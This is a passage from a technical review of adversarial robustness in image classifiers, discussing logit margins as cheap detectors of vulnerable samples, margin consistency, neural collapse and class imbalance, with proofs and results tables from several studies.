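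Their most direct evidence comes from a regression task. They trained a small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes in drawings, froze it, and fitted four single-output heads to predict the shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. They then attacked each head at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255 and divided the increase in error by the length of the head's weight vector, which gives roughly how far the attack moved the features along that vector.

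| Feature map | Total feature shift | Size | Orientation | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinarily trained | 23.80 | 3.32 | 1.20 | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| Random weights | 29.25 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 1.84 |

On the ordinary features, the head for size is 2.8 times as sensitive as the head for orientation, so the head does more than measure. The best reply to this objection is in the same table, where replacing the ordinary feature map with the adversarially trained one reduces the sensitivity of every head by a factor of at least 13. The choice of direction matters, but in this experiment it matters much less than the feature map.

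A second reply is that the features constrain which head training produces. Yang and colleagues show that if the features of the classes already form a simplex, gradient descent from small initial weights turns each weight vector towards the features of its own class. The features then determine the head's directions, and nothing in that process favours directions with a low gain. Their proof assumes one training sample per class, and they note that the alignment fails when the features are less symmetrical.

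Nern and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fitted their heads to clean images only, so their studies don't show how much a head could improve robustness by using low-gain directions. The closest test is Wang's elaborate distance head, which was trained adversarially on frozen feature maps that were already robust and raised robust accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points. Ordinary features might leave more room for improvement, because adversarial training has not reduced their gain in the directions that separate the classes. They might leave less if their gain is high in every such direction.

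## The view that the margin at the head shows which samples are vulnerable

Robust accuracy measures a network's behaviour on a whole test set, but a user often needs to know whether a small perturbation could change the prediction for a single image. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks at 8/255 on some images and fail on others. Identifying the vulnerable images normally requires attacking every image, which is too slow for a real-time system.

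Ngnawé and colleagues propose replacing the input margin with the logit margin, which takes almost no compute to calculate. Their proposal is compatible with the view that the feature map causes the vulnerability, because it requires only that images with small logit margins also tend to have small input margins.

### Margin consistency and its theorem

Let $d_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the input margin of $x$ and $d_{\text{out}}(x)$ its logit margin. A network is margin-consistent if, for every two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

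$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

The two margins then rank all inputs in the same order, though their sizes can be very different. This would happen, for example, in a network whose logit margin always equals the square of the input margin.

An image is vulnerable at $\varepsilon$ if its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$. A simple detector flags every image whose logit margin is at most some threshold $\lambda$. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every finite set of images and every $\varepsilon$, some $\lambda$ makes the detector flag all the vulnerable images and no others.

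To prove the first direction, assume the network is margin-consistent. Let $x_0$ be the vulnerable image in the set with the largest input margin, and set $\lambda = d_{\text{out}}(x_0)$. An image in the set is vulnerable exactly when its input margin is at most that of $x_0$, which by margin consistency holds exactly when its logit margin is at most $\lambda$. If no image is vulnerable, any $\lambda$ below the smallest logit margin works.

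For the other direction, suppose the two margins order a pair of images differently, so that $d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$ but $d_{\text{in}}(x_1) > d_{\text{in}}(x_2)$. Set $\varepsilon = d_{\text{in}}(x_2)$. Then $x_2$ is vulnerable and $x_1$ isn't, but every threshold $\lambda$ high enough to flag $x_2$ also flags $x_1$, so no $\lambda$ separates the two.

The second argument does not cover two images with exactly the same input margin but different logit margins. Such a pair violates the definition but causes no detection error, because at any $\varepsilon$ the images are either both vulnerable or both robust. Exact ties are rare, so this gap hardly matters in practice.

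The proof uses no facts about neural networks and would work for any other score in place of the logit margin. It is useful because it reduces detecting vulnerable samples to a testable question about rankings. A single misordered pair violates the definition of margin consistency, so real networks can only be expected to satisfy it to some degree.

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that logit margins rank samples in the same order as input margins. Suppose that the logit margin can never exceed the input margin. One image could have an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 0.9, and another an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 0.5. Both respect the bound, but the logit margins rank them in the wrong order. This can happen because the bound does not limit how far a logit margin can fall below the input margin.

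### Three measures of agreement

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, all robustly trained. They took most of them from RobustBench and trained five small ones themselves. The networks include ordinary and wide residual networks and two sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer. They compared the logit margins of the 10,000 test images with the FAB estimates of the input margins.

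Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Suppose four images have input margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and logit margins of 1, 3, 2 and 4. Five of the six pairs agree and one doesn't, so $\tau = 5/6 - 1/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and a value of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs agree.

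The other two measures concern detection at a particular $\varepsilon$. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The false positive rate at 95% detection is more practical. It is the share of robust images that the detector flags when its threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

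### Results on robustly trained networks

In 30 of the 32 networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85; in the other two it was 0.28 and 0.43. At 8/255, the same 30 networks had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 and a false positive rate between 12% and 33%. The table shows eight of them. Ngnawé and colleagues trained two of these, one with standard adversarial training and one with MART, a variant that treats misclassified training images differently. The groups of Debenedetti, Cui, Addepalli, Hendrycks, Rice and Rade created the other six.

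| Network | Images | $\tau$ | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.76% | 39.12% |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-M12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.943 | 32.76% | 57.27% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.969 | 17.90% | 67.73% |
| Standard, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.23% | 36.91% |
| Addepalli, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.26% | 51.06% |
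| Hendrycks, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.944 | 30.40% | 28.42% |
| Rice, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.966 | 18.14% | 18.95% |
| Rade, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.36% | 28.88% |

The agreement doesn't depend on how robust the network is. Cui's network has almost twice the robust accuracy of the one with standard adversarial training, but their values of $\tau$ differ by only 0.02. Rice's network is the least robust of all 32 and has one of the higher values, so a network can be vulnerable on most images while its margins still rank them well.

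The networks rank somewhat differently by $\tau$ than by false positive rate. Debenedetti's network has nearly the same $\tau$ as Cui's but almost twice the false positive rate. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of images equally, whereas a detector at 8/255 is affected only by the order of images on opposite sides of that limit. If two images have input margins of 1/255 and 2/255, putting them in the wrong order lowers $\tau$ but does not affect this detector.

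Even a high AUROC leaves many false alarms. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable, and a detector set to catch 95% of them has a false positive rate of 18%. It catches 3,800 vulnerable images and misses 200. It also flags 1,080 of the 6,000 robust images, so more than a fifth of its warnings are false. This is good enough for choosing which images to examine more closely, but 200 missed images could be too many where each failure is serious.

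The results hold at other perturbation limits and on other data. For the networks of Addepalli and Rade, the AUROC stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 as the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255. On 1,000 ImageNet images, five networks had a $\tau$ between 0.63 and 0.78 and false positive rates of 25% to 36% at a limit of 4/255. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations had a $\tau$ between 0.66 and 0.80 and false positive rates of only 6% to 22% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

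### Why each network needs its own threshold

The threshold for 95% detection at 8/255 was 1.20 for Addepalli's network and 11.04 for the one with standard adversarial training, although both are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as robust on the first network and vulnerable on the second. On CIFAR-100, the thresholds ranged from 1.36 to 3.42.

Such differences are unsurprising, because rescaling the head changes every logit margin without moving any decision boundary. The images keep the same order by margin, so $\tau$ and the AUROC stay the same. Logit margins can therefore rank images within one network, but they can't be used to compare two networks.

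Setting the threshold requires attacking a sample of images. The detection is "free", as in the paper's title, only after this calibration.

### Screening images and estimating robust accuracy

The most direct use of the margin is to screen images as they arrive. A system can flag those with small logit margins and send them to a person, a stronger attack or a formal verifier. Exact feature margins would rank the images about equally well but take longer to compute when there are many classes.

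Ngnawé and colleagues also use the logit margin to estimate robust accuracy on a large test set without attacking all of it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the test images, for example 500, and estimate their input margins with an attack.
2. Mark each image in the subset as vulnerable or robust at the chosen $\varepsilon$.
3. Choose the threshold $\lambda$ that best reproduces the robust accuracy of the subset, considering only thresholds that detect at least 80% of its vulnerable images.
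4. Over the full test set, count the images that the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above $\lambda$.

For the 30 networks with high $\tau$, the estimate from 500 images differed from the AutoAttack figure by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, averaged over ten random subsets. For the other two networks, it differed by 11.1 and 14.7 points. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 100 images gave a good estimate for some networks.

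The logit margins of the other 9,500 images seem to add only a little, because attacking 500 random images and counting those still classified correctly already gives a fairly accurate estimate. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error of that estimate is about 2.2 points, which means an average error of about 1.8 points. At 30%, a typical value for the CIFAR-100 networks, the average error is about 1.6 points. The margin-based estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points for the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and 1.3 points for the CIFAR-100 networks. Some of this remaining error comes from the mismatch between FAB and AutoAttack, however, so the margins may be more helpful than they appear here.

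The procedure has other advantages over a simple count. A small variation of it estimates the share of vulnerable images in a large unlabeled collection. The logit margins also show which classes are most fragile. Robust networks often protect some classes much better than others, and in a network with high $\tau$ that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, the logit margins showed the same differences between classes as the input margins.

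### What the logit margin leaves out

The method is of little use for ordinary networks, because almost every image is vulnerable at 8/255. A detector that flags every image would be right almost every time, but it wouldn't separate the vulnerable images from the few others. The logit margin might still rank images by their tiny input margins, but Ngnawé and colleagues studied only robustly trained networks.

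A large logit margin also doesn't prove that an individual image is robust. Even the reference values in the experiment are only upper bounds on the input margin. If the attack fails on too many of a network's images, there are too few of these values to compare with the logit margins.

A misclassified image is also not necessarily vulnerable. If it lies deep inside the wrong class, it has a large input margin and usually a large logit margin, so this detector correctly classifies it as robust. The input margin measures only the distance to the nearest change of class, so two images can have the same input margin even if one has a single narrow direction in which the class changes and the other has many.

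Long training could make the logit margin less useful for identifying vulnerable samples. Papyan and colleagues found that when training continues after the network fits all its training data, the feature vectors of each class contract towards a single point. If they met exactly, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin could not be used to rank them by vulnerability. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the contraction is never complete in practice, and they suspect that each feature vector's remaining distance from the class average carries the information about vulnerability.

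### An application to lung tissue

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pathology. Its networks classify microscope slides of a common lung cancer into five growth patterns, which matter for prognosis and treatment. A slide is too large to process at once, so the network computes features for many small patches and combines them in a weighted average. A linear head then classifies the average.

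They use the logit margin during training as well as afterwards. Each slide receives the weight

$$1 + \gamma\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_0 - d_{\text{out}}(x)}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $m_0$ is a chosen margin, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ set the strength and smoothness of the effect. Slides with small margins thus count for more. Two further loss terms pull slides of the same class together in feature space and keep their features similar after a perturbation.

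The accuracy of their best network rose from 91.73% to 95.89% with both extra loss terms, which means it classified about six more of the 143 slides correctly. The same network reached 78.7% on slides from a second collection. Their comparison adds the two terms one at a time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by margin.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues support margin consistency with a Kendall correlation of 0.88 on the training data and 0.64 on the validation data. But these correlations are between the logit margin and the feature margin, which are both computed from the same head and feature vector. If all weight differences had equal length, the correlation would be exactly 1, however fragile the network was. They report no input margins estimated by attack, and their loss perturbs the features instead of the image. They therefore apply margin consistency without testing whether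 a small logit margin identifies slides whose prediction could be flipped by a small change to the image.

### Confidence and perturbation tests

A more obvious way to judge a prediction is to change the image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked what such tests add to the original output. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, increased brightness, increased contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their score combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class unchanged with the average shift in the highest softmax probability.

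Part of their answer is a simple inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the list of logits. The prediction can switch from class $i$ to class $j$ only if the rival makes up the whole logit margin, so

$$d_{\text{out}}(x) \;\le\; \Delta_j - \Delta_i \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

This is the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, taking the logits as the features. The difference between any two classes' weight vectors then has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is always $\sqrt{2}$.

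A perturbation test can add information about errors only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of correct predictions with the same original output. Kalita and Singh grouped images by logit margin and found almost no such difference. Within a group, the distance the logits moved separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. In the convolutional networks, that distance was also nearly unrelated to the margin, so most of the predictions that flipped had small margins.

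The perturbation score did worse than the original output at finding errors. For convolutional networks with frozen features and a newly trained head, it had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the highest softmax probability and 0.874 for the logit margin. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

These results are encouraging for the logit margin, but they don't directly address adversarial vulnerability. The networks had no adversarial training, the changes to the images were mild and fixed in advance, and most of the tests were for wrong predictions rather than small input margins. An attacker searches for the perturbation that moves the logits furthest towards another class, and how far they move may vary much more between images than it does under fixed changes.

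Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to derive a guarantee based on the logit margin. They take a calibration set of unlabelled images and compute $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$ for each image under each of the six changes, keeping the largest value per image. With 1,000 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. If a new image comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. An image whose logit margin is above the threshold can flip only if its value also exceeds the threshold.

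The guarantee held in all 84 runs. The rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and in the worst run 0.3% of images flipped despite being certified. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. The same method would not give a guarantee against attackers, because that would require knowing the largest movement that any permitted perturbation can cause, and an attack may fail to find it.

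### Images crafted to have a large margin

The adversarial images that FAB produced had small logit margins. For Addepalli's network, 99% of the margins were at or below 0.01, far below the detection threshold of 1.20. For Cui's network, 99% were at or below 1.32, closer to its threshold of 2.02. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the detector would flag these images along with the vulnerable clean ones.

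This is to be expected of FAB, which stops just past the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are nearly equal. An attacker with perturbation budget left can push the image further into the wrong class and raise its logit margin.

The resulting image is still vulnerable. Its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$, because it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, which the network assigns to another class. If the network were margin-consistent on all inputs, as the definition requires, a threshold that flags every vulnerable input would also flag every adversarial image. An attacker who gets past the detector has therefore found an input where margin consistency fails. A high $\tau$ on ordinary test images doesn't measure how common such inputs are.

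Adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence are easy to produce in ordinary networks. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent and tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones by their highest softmax probability. The AUROC was 0.370 at 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. At 8/255 they nearly always did, so a detector that flags low confidence would pass them and flag clean images instead.

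Their perturbation score did much better against this attack, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. They then gave the attacker a second goal of keeping the new prediction stable under the six mild changes. With a strong weight on that goal, the AUROC at 4/255 fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction, down from 98%. They did not try stronger attacks, which might achieve both goals.

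Robust training may make a large margin harder to fake, since it limits how far a perturbation of 8/255 can move the logits. To test this, one could maximise the logit margin of a wrong class within the permitted budget and count how many resulting images exceed the detection threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues leave crafted inputs to future research. They also cite Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial images is about as hard as classifying them correctly. A threshold on the logits is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who can already defeat the network.

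## How unequal the distances between class weight vectors are

When the weight differences have unequal lengths, the logit margin and the feature margin can rank samples differently, as they did in the three-class example. How much the two rankings can differ in a trained network depends on the ratio of the longest weight difference to the shortest.

### A limit on reordering

Suppose that every weight difference norm lies between $m$ and $M$. Take a sample with logit margin $g$ and feature margin $d$. Every rival's logit gap is at least $g$ and every norm is at most $M$, so no boundary is closer than $g/M$. The runner-up's gap is exactly $g$ and its norm is at least $m$, so its boundary is no further away than $g/m$. Hence

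$$\frac{g}{M} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{g}{m}.$$

Now suppose that sample 1 has the larger logit margin but the smaller feature margin. Then

$$\frac{g_1}{M} \le d_1 < d_2 \le \frac{g_2}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g_1}{g_2} < \frac{M}{m}.$$

Two samples can therefore swap places only if their logit margins differ by a factor of less than $M/m$. Samples A and B in the example have logit margins of 2 and 1.5, which differ by a factor of 1.33. Both belong to class 1, whose weight differences have lengths 0.5 and 3, so a swap was possible at any factor below 6. By the same reasoning, a class can have a nearer boundary than the runner-up only if its logit gap is less than $M/m$ times the logit margin.

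If the logit margins of a test set were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a ratio of 1.2 between the longest and shortest weight differences would mean that a sixth of all sample pairs could change order, and a ratio of 2 would mean that half could. Far fewer pairs would actually do so, because the sample with the larger logit margin must also have a nearest boundary with a long weight difference, and the other sample must have one with a short weight difference.

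Rescaling the whole head changes the norms but not $M/m$. Rescaling individual features does change $M/m$. In the example, moving the factor of 10 from the feature map to the head lowered the ratio for class 1 from 6 to 1.7 without changing the classifier, so a low ratio is not a sign of robustness.

### Neural collapse and the simplex arrangement

Ordinary training on balanced data tends to make the weight differences equal. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three network designs on seven image collections and kept going long after the networks had fitted nearly all their training images. They saw four changes, which they named neural collapse:

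- The feature vectors of each class contract towards their average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and spread as far apart as possible.
- The class weight vectors line up with these averages, apart from a common scale.
- The head's predictions agree more and more often with the rule that picks the nearest class average.

The arrangement in the second and third items is the simplex. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of its vectors is $-1/(K-1)$. If the vectors have length 1, the distance between any two is

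$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos} = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}},$$

which is 1.491 for 10 classes and 1.421 for 100.

No arrangement of $K$ unit vectors has a larger minimum distance than the simplex. The squared distances over all pairs add up to $K^2 - \|\sum_k w_k\|^2$, which is at most $K^2$. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the average squared distance is at most $2K/(K-1)$, and the smallest can't exceed the average. In the simplex, every pair's squared distance equals this bound.

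Under exact collapse $M$ equals $m$, and the head can't reorder any samples. Real networks only approach this state, but small deviations change the ratio $M/m$ little. With ten classes, it stays below 1.16 if lengths are within 5% of the average and cosines are within 0.05 of $-1/9$. An untrained head also comes close. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines between ten random vectors of equal length will rarely exceed 0.13 in absolute value, which gives a ratio of about 1.14. A network with nearly equal distances therefore need not have learned anything unusual.

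Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, explain the drift towards the simplex with a simplified model. They keep the head and replace the rest of the network with feature vectors that training can move freely, limiting the average squared length of these vectors and placing a similar limit on the weight vectors. If all classes have the same number of training samples, every optimal solution under the cross-entropy loss is a simplex, with each feature vector pointing the same way as its class's weight vector. The model contains no images, so the visual similarity of classes such as cats and dogs has no effect on the solution.

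Features collapse on the training images, but Hui and colleagues found that they stay spread out on test images. But the weight vectors are the same for every image, so equal distances between them keep the two margins in the same order on test images too.

### Whether collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues claimed that neural collapse makes networks more robust to adversarial perturbations, partly on the basis of a theorem about noise. They place the class averages within a sphere, add Gaussian noise to the features, and let the noise shrink towards zero. The simplex then gives the lowest error rate a linear head can achieve, because its feature margin is large. The probability of an error falls roughly as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the feature margin at a class average, half the distance to the nearest other average. The theorem doesn't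 cover perturbations that an attacker chooses and applies to the pixels.

For the rest of their evidence, they ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each combination of network and image collection, and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image vector. Between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch, the average rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the combinations. The mean is almost ten times the median, which indicates that a few combinations gained a lot and most gained little. The feature map also kept changing over these epochs, so the timing doesn't show that the arrangement of the head caused the gain. Mickisch and colleagues, who also used DeepFool, saw the average input margin fall during most of training.

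Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the claim directly by training a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then attacking the training images with ten steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The normally trained networks collapsed as expected, and random noise of the same size as the perturbations barely disturbed the arrangement. The attack, however, reduced their accuracy to 0%. It moved the images' feature vectors from their own class average to nearly the direction of another class's average, an effect Su and colleagues call cluster leaping.

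A jump of this kind goes much further than necessary for the attack to succeed. In a collapsed network, the boundary lies halfway between two class averages, so features that land near another average have moved about twice the feature margin. The simplex already gives the largest possible margin for weight vectors and features of the given lengths.

Adversarially trained networks also collapsed. The features of their clean and perturbed training images formed two simplexes that coincided, although the perturbed features were more spread out around the class averages. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the predicted probabilities change under attack. Networks trained with it were robust, but their features were about ten times as spread out as those of the other adversarially trained networks and didn't approach a simplex.

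A simplex is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The normally and adversarially trained networks had nearly the same head geometry but very different accuracy under attack, so this geometry can't explain the difference. This agrees with the failure of the fixed-centre heads, which started from the simplex instead of moving towards it during training. Head geometry could still have a smaller effect, since the experiment doesn't compare heads with equally and unequally spaced weight vectors on the same features.

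Su and colleagues also looked for the layer where the attack takes effect. In the early layers of a normally trained network, clean and attacked images were about equally collapsed, and assigning each image to the nearest class average still classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly. This figure overstates the robustness of the early-layer classifiers, because the attack targeted the whole network rather than those classifiers. But it does suggest that the later layers of the feature map turn a small disturbance into a change of class.

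Researchers still draw opposite lessons from neural collapse. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for networks that classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, seeks robustness through equal angles between class centres. It credits this idea to studies in which a fixed simplex head improved accuracy on imbalanced data. Samanta and colleagues want to replace the simplex with separate blocks of features for each class, because they think a simplex spreads each class's information over too many dimensions. The choice hardly changes the distances between weight vectors. Vectors in separate blocks are perpendicular, so unit vectors are 1.414 apart, compared with 1.421 for a simplex with 100 classes.

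### Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin

Ngnawé and colleagues measured how much the inequality matters in robustly trained networks. For 13 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, they computed the exact feature margin of each test image, then used these margins to repeat their comparison with the input margins estimated by attack. The table shows nine of the networks. The false positive rates are again at 95% detection for a limit of 8/255.

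| Network | Images | $\tau$, logit margin | $\tau$, feature margin | False positives, logit margin | False positives, feature margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, WideResNet-28-4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 82.56% | 80.57% |
| Xu, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 83.42% | 82.44% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 17.90% | 14.77% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 30.93% | 25.73% |
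| Standard, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 23.23% | 23.75% |
| Addepalli, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 13.26% | 11.50% |
| Hendrycks, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 30.40% | 30.40% |
| Wu, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 23.34% | 22.55% |
| Rade, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12.36% | 12.20% |

On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ rose by at most 0.04, and on CIFAR-100 it changed by at most 0.01. Ngnawé and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is right for CIFAR-100 and for the overall ranking, but less so for detection on CIFAR-10. The false positive rate there fell for 12 of the 13 networks, by an average of 2.3 points over all 13. For the TRADES network it fell by 5.2 points, or 52 fewer false alarms per 1,000 robust images.

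The limit on reordering helps explain why detection can improve while $\tau$ hardly moves. A detector that flags images with a feature margin of at most $\varphi$ must pass any image with a logit margin above $M\varphi$ and flag any with a logit margin of at most $m\varphi$. The distances between weight vectors affect the decision only for images with logit margins between these two values, and these images may be a small share of the test set. But the threshold for 95% detection depends on the vulnerable images with the largest margins. If dividing by the distances moves some of these images down the ranking, the threshold can fall, and many robust images just below the old threshold no longer cause false alarms.

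The ranking got slightly worse for the network with standard adversarial training, so exact distances in feature space don't always give a better ranking. A more accurate feature margin can be a worse guide to the input margin if the gain differs between boundaries, as it did in the example with $h(x) = (10x_1, x_2)$.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimate that finding the nearest boundary can take a second per image, compared with microseconds for the logit margin. It should take much less, because the weight differences don't depend on the image, so one can compute their lengths once and store them. Each new image then needs one division per rival class and a search for the smallest result.

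Unequal weight differences were a minor reason for the poor ranking in the two networks with a low $\tau$. The groups of Ding and of Xu (not the Xu of the orthogonal head) had trained these networks to enlarge the input margins directly. Correcting for the unequal differences raised their $\tau$ by only 0.04 and 0.02. Ngnawé and colleagues then trained a small five-layer network to predict each image's margin from its feature vector, using 5,000 training images with known margin estimates. This raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding's network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for Xu's, so the features contained much more information about vulnerability than the distance to the nearest hyperplane did.

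### Imbalanced training data

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images in every class, but many datasets are imbalanced. Fang and colleagues cite a set of scene photographs in which the largest classes have about eight times as many images as the smallest, and a language dataset where the ratio can exceed 100. In their simplified model, the class weight vectors no longer form a simplex when the classes are imbalanced. The weight vectors of the small classes draw closer together as the ratio grows, and in their calculations they merge at a finite ratio, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. They proved that the differences between these vectors tend to zero as the ratio tends to infinity, but left the proof of an exact merger at a finite ratio to future work.

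They then looked for the effect in a VGG network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They kept all 5,000 training images in each of three, five or seven classes and only a fraction in the rest. In both networks, once the imbalance was large enough, the angles between the weight vectors of the small classes shrank to zero and the vectors had almost the same length. The model also predicted the imbalance ratio at which this happens quite accurately.

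Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, trace the merger to the gradient of the cross-entropy. One step of training moves the weight vector of class $k$ in the direction

$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{class } k} \big(1 - p_k(x)\big)\, h(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \,\notin\, \text{class } k} p_k(x)\, h(x).$$

The first sum pulls the vector towards the features of its own class, and the second pushes it away from those of all the other classes. Suppose seven classes have 5,000 images each and three have five each. For a small class, the first sum has 5 terms and the second has 35,010. The same 35,000 images appear in the second sum for all three small classes, so training pushes their weight vectors in nearly the same direction.

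If the head is a fixed simplex, the distances between class weight vectors stay equal. Yang, Chen and colleagues proved that in the simplified model the features then settle on the same simplex, however unequal the class sizes are. They also report higher accuracy on several imbalanced datasets, measured on clean images.

With a trainable head, $m$ approaches zero as the vectors merge, and $M/m$ grows without bound. The limit on reordering then rules out almost no reorderings for a sample from a small class.

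### What happens when two weight vectors merge

One might expect samples from merging classes to end up very close to a boundary, since their logits become almost equal. Write $w_i - w_j = t\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $t$ is the weight difference norm. The logit gap is $t\,(u\cdot z) + (b_i - b_j)$, so the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2} = u\cdot z + \frac{b_i - b_j}{t}.$$

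If the biases are equal, the distance is $u \cdot z$, whatever the value of $t$. For a sample with $u \cdot z = 4$, the logit gap is 2 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.005$, but the distance is 4 in both cases. The boundary doesn't move because the gap and the norm shrink by the same factor. A ranking by logit margin would still move this sample from a safe position to one of the most vulnerable.

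Unequal biases move the boundary instead. If $b_i$ exceeds $b_j$ by 0.1, the distance grows from 4.2 at $t = 0.5$ to 24 at $t = 0.005$. The network then assigns the region around the sample to class $i$ and rarely predicts class $j$. The two classes tie everywhere only if their vectors and biases are both exactly equal, and then there is no boundary to measure.

Minority collapse can still reduce the feature margin through the feature map. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that separates the features of class $i$ from class $j$ is $p_j\,(w_i - w_j)$. As the two weight vectors merge, this term shrinks, so training does little to pull the classes apart. Their features may then overlap, with small values of $u \cdot z$ on both sides of the boundary. Fang and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to make matters worse for the small classes, but they didn't run attacks.

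### Robust training on long-tailed data

A long-tailed dataset has a few large classes and many small ones, called tail classes. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) finds that after adversarial training on such data, smaller classes have shorter weight vectors. This alone makes the distances between the vectors unequal. If all vectors are perpendicular, with length 1 for large classes and 0.5 for tail classes, the distance is 1.41 between two large classes, 1.12 between a large class and a tail class, and 0.71 between two tail classes. The ratio $M/m$ is then 2.

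As a remedy, *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* proposes combining rebalanced training with a cosine head, which gives every weight vector the same length. Equal lengths would bring the distances in this example back to 1.41, but wouldn't undo minority collapse, in which the angles between vectors also shrink.

Class imbalance can harm robustness even when there is only one weight difference, so that $M$ equals $m$. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) analyses this case, using a linear classifier for two classes with Gaussian data. The rare class is less robust under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The best ordinary and the best adversarially trained classifier both give all input values the same weight, so their boundaries are parallel and differ only in position. This is probably because an attacker moves the two classes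 towards each other, and when classes overlap more, the boundary that minimises total errors shifts towards the rare class. The harm here comes from the bias, so comparing the norms of weight differences would not reveal it.

### Similar classes and heads built from text

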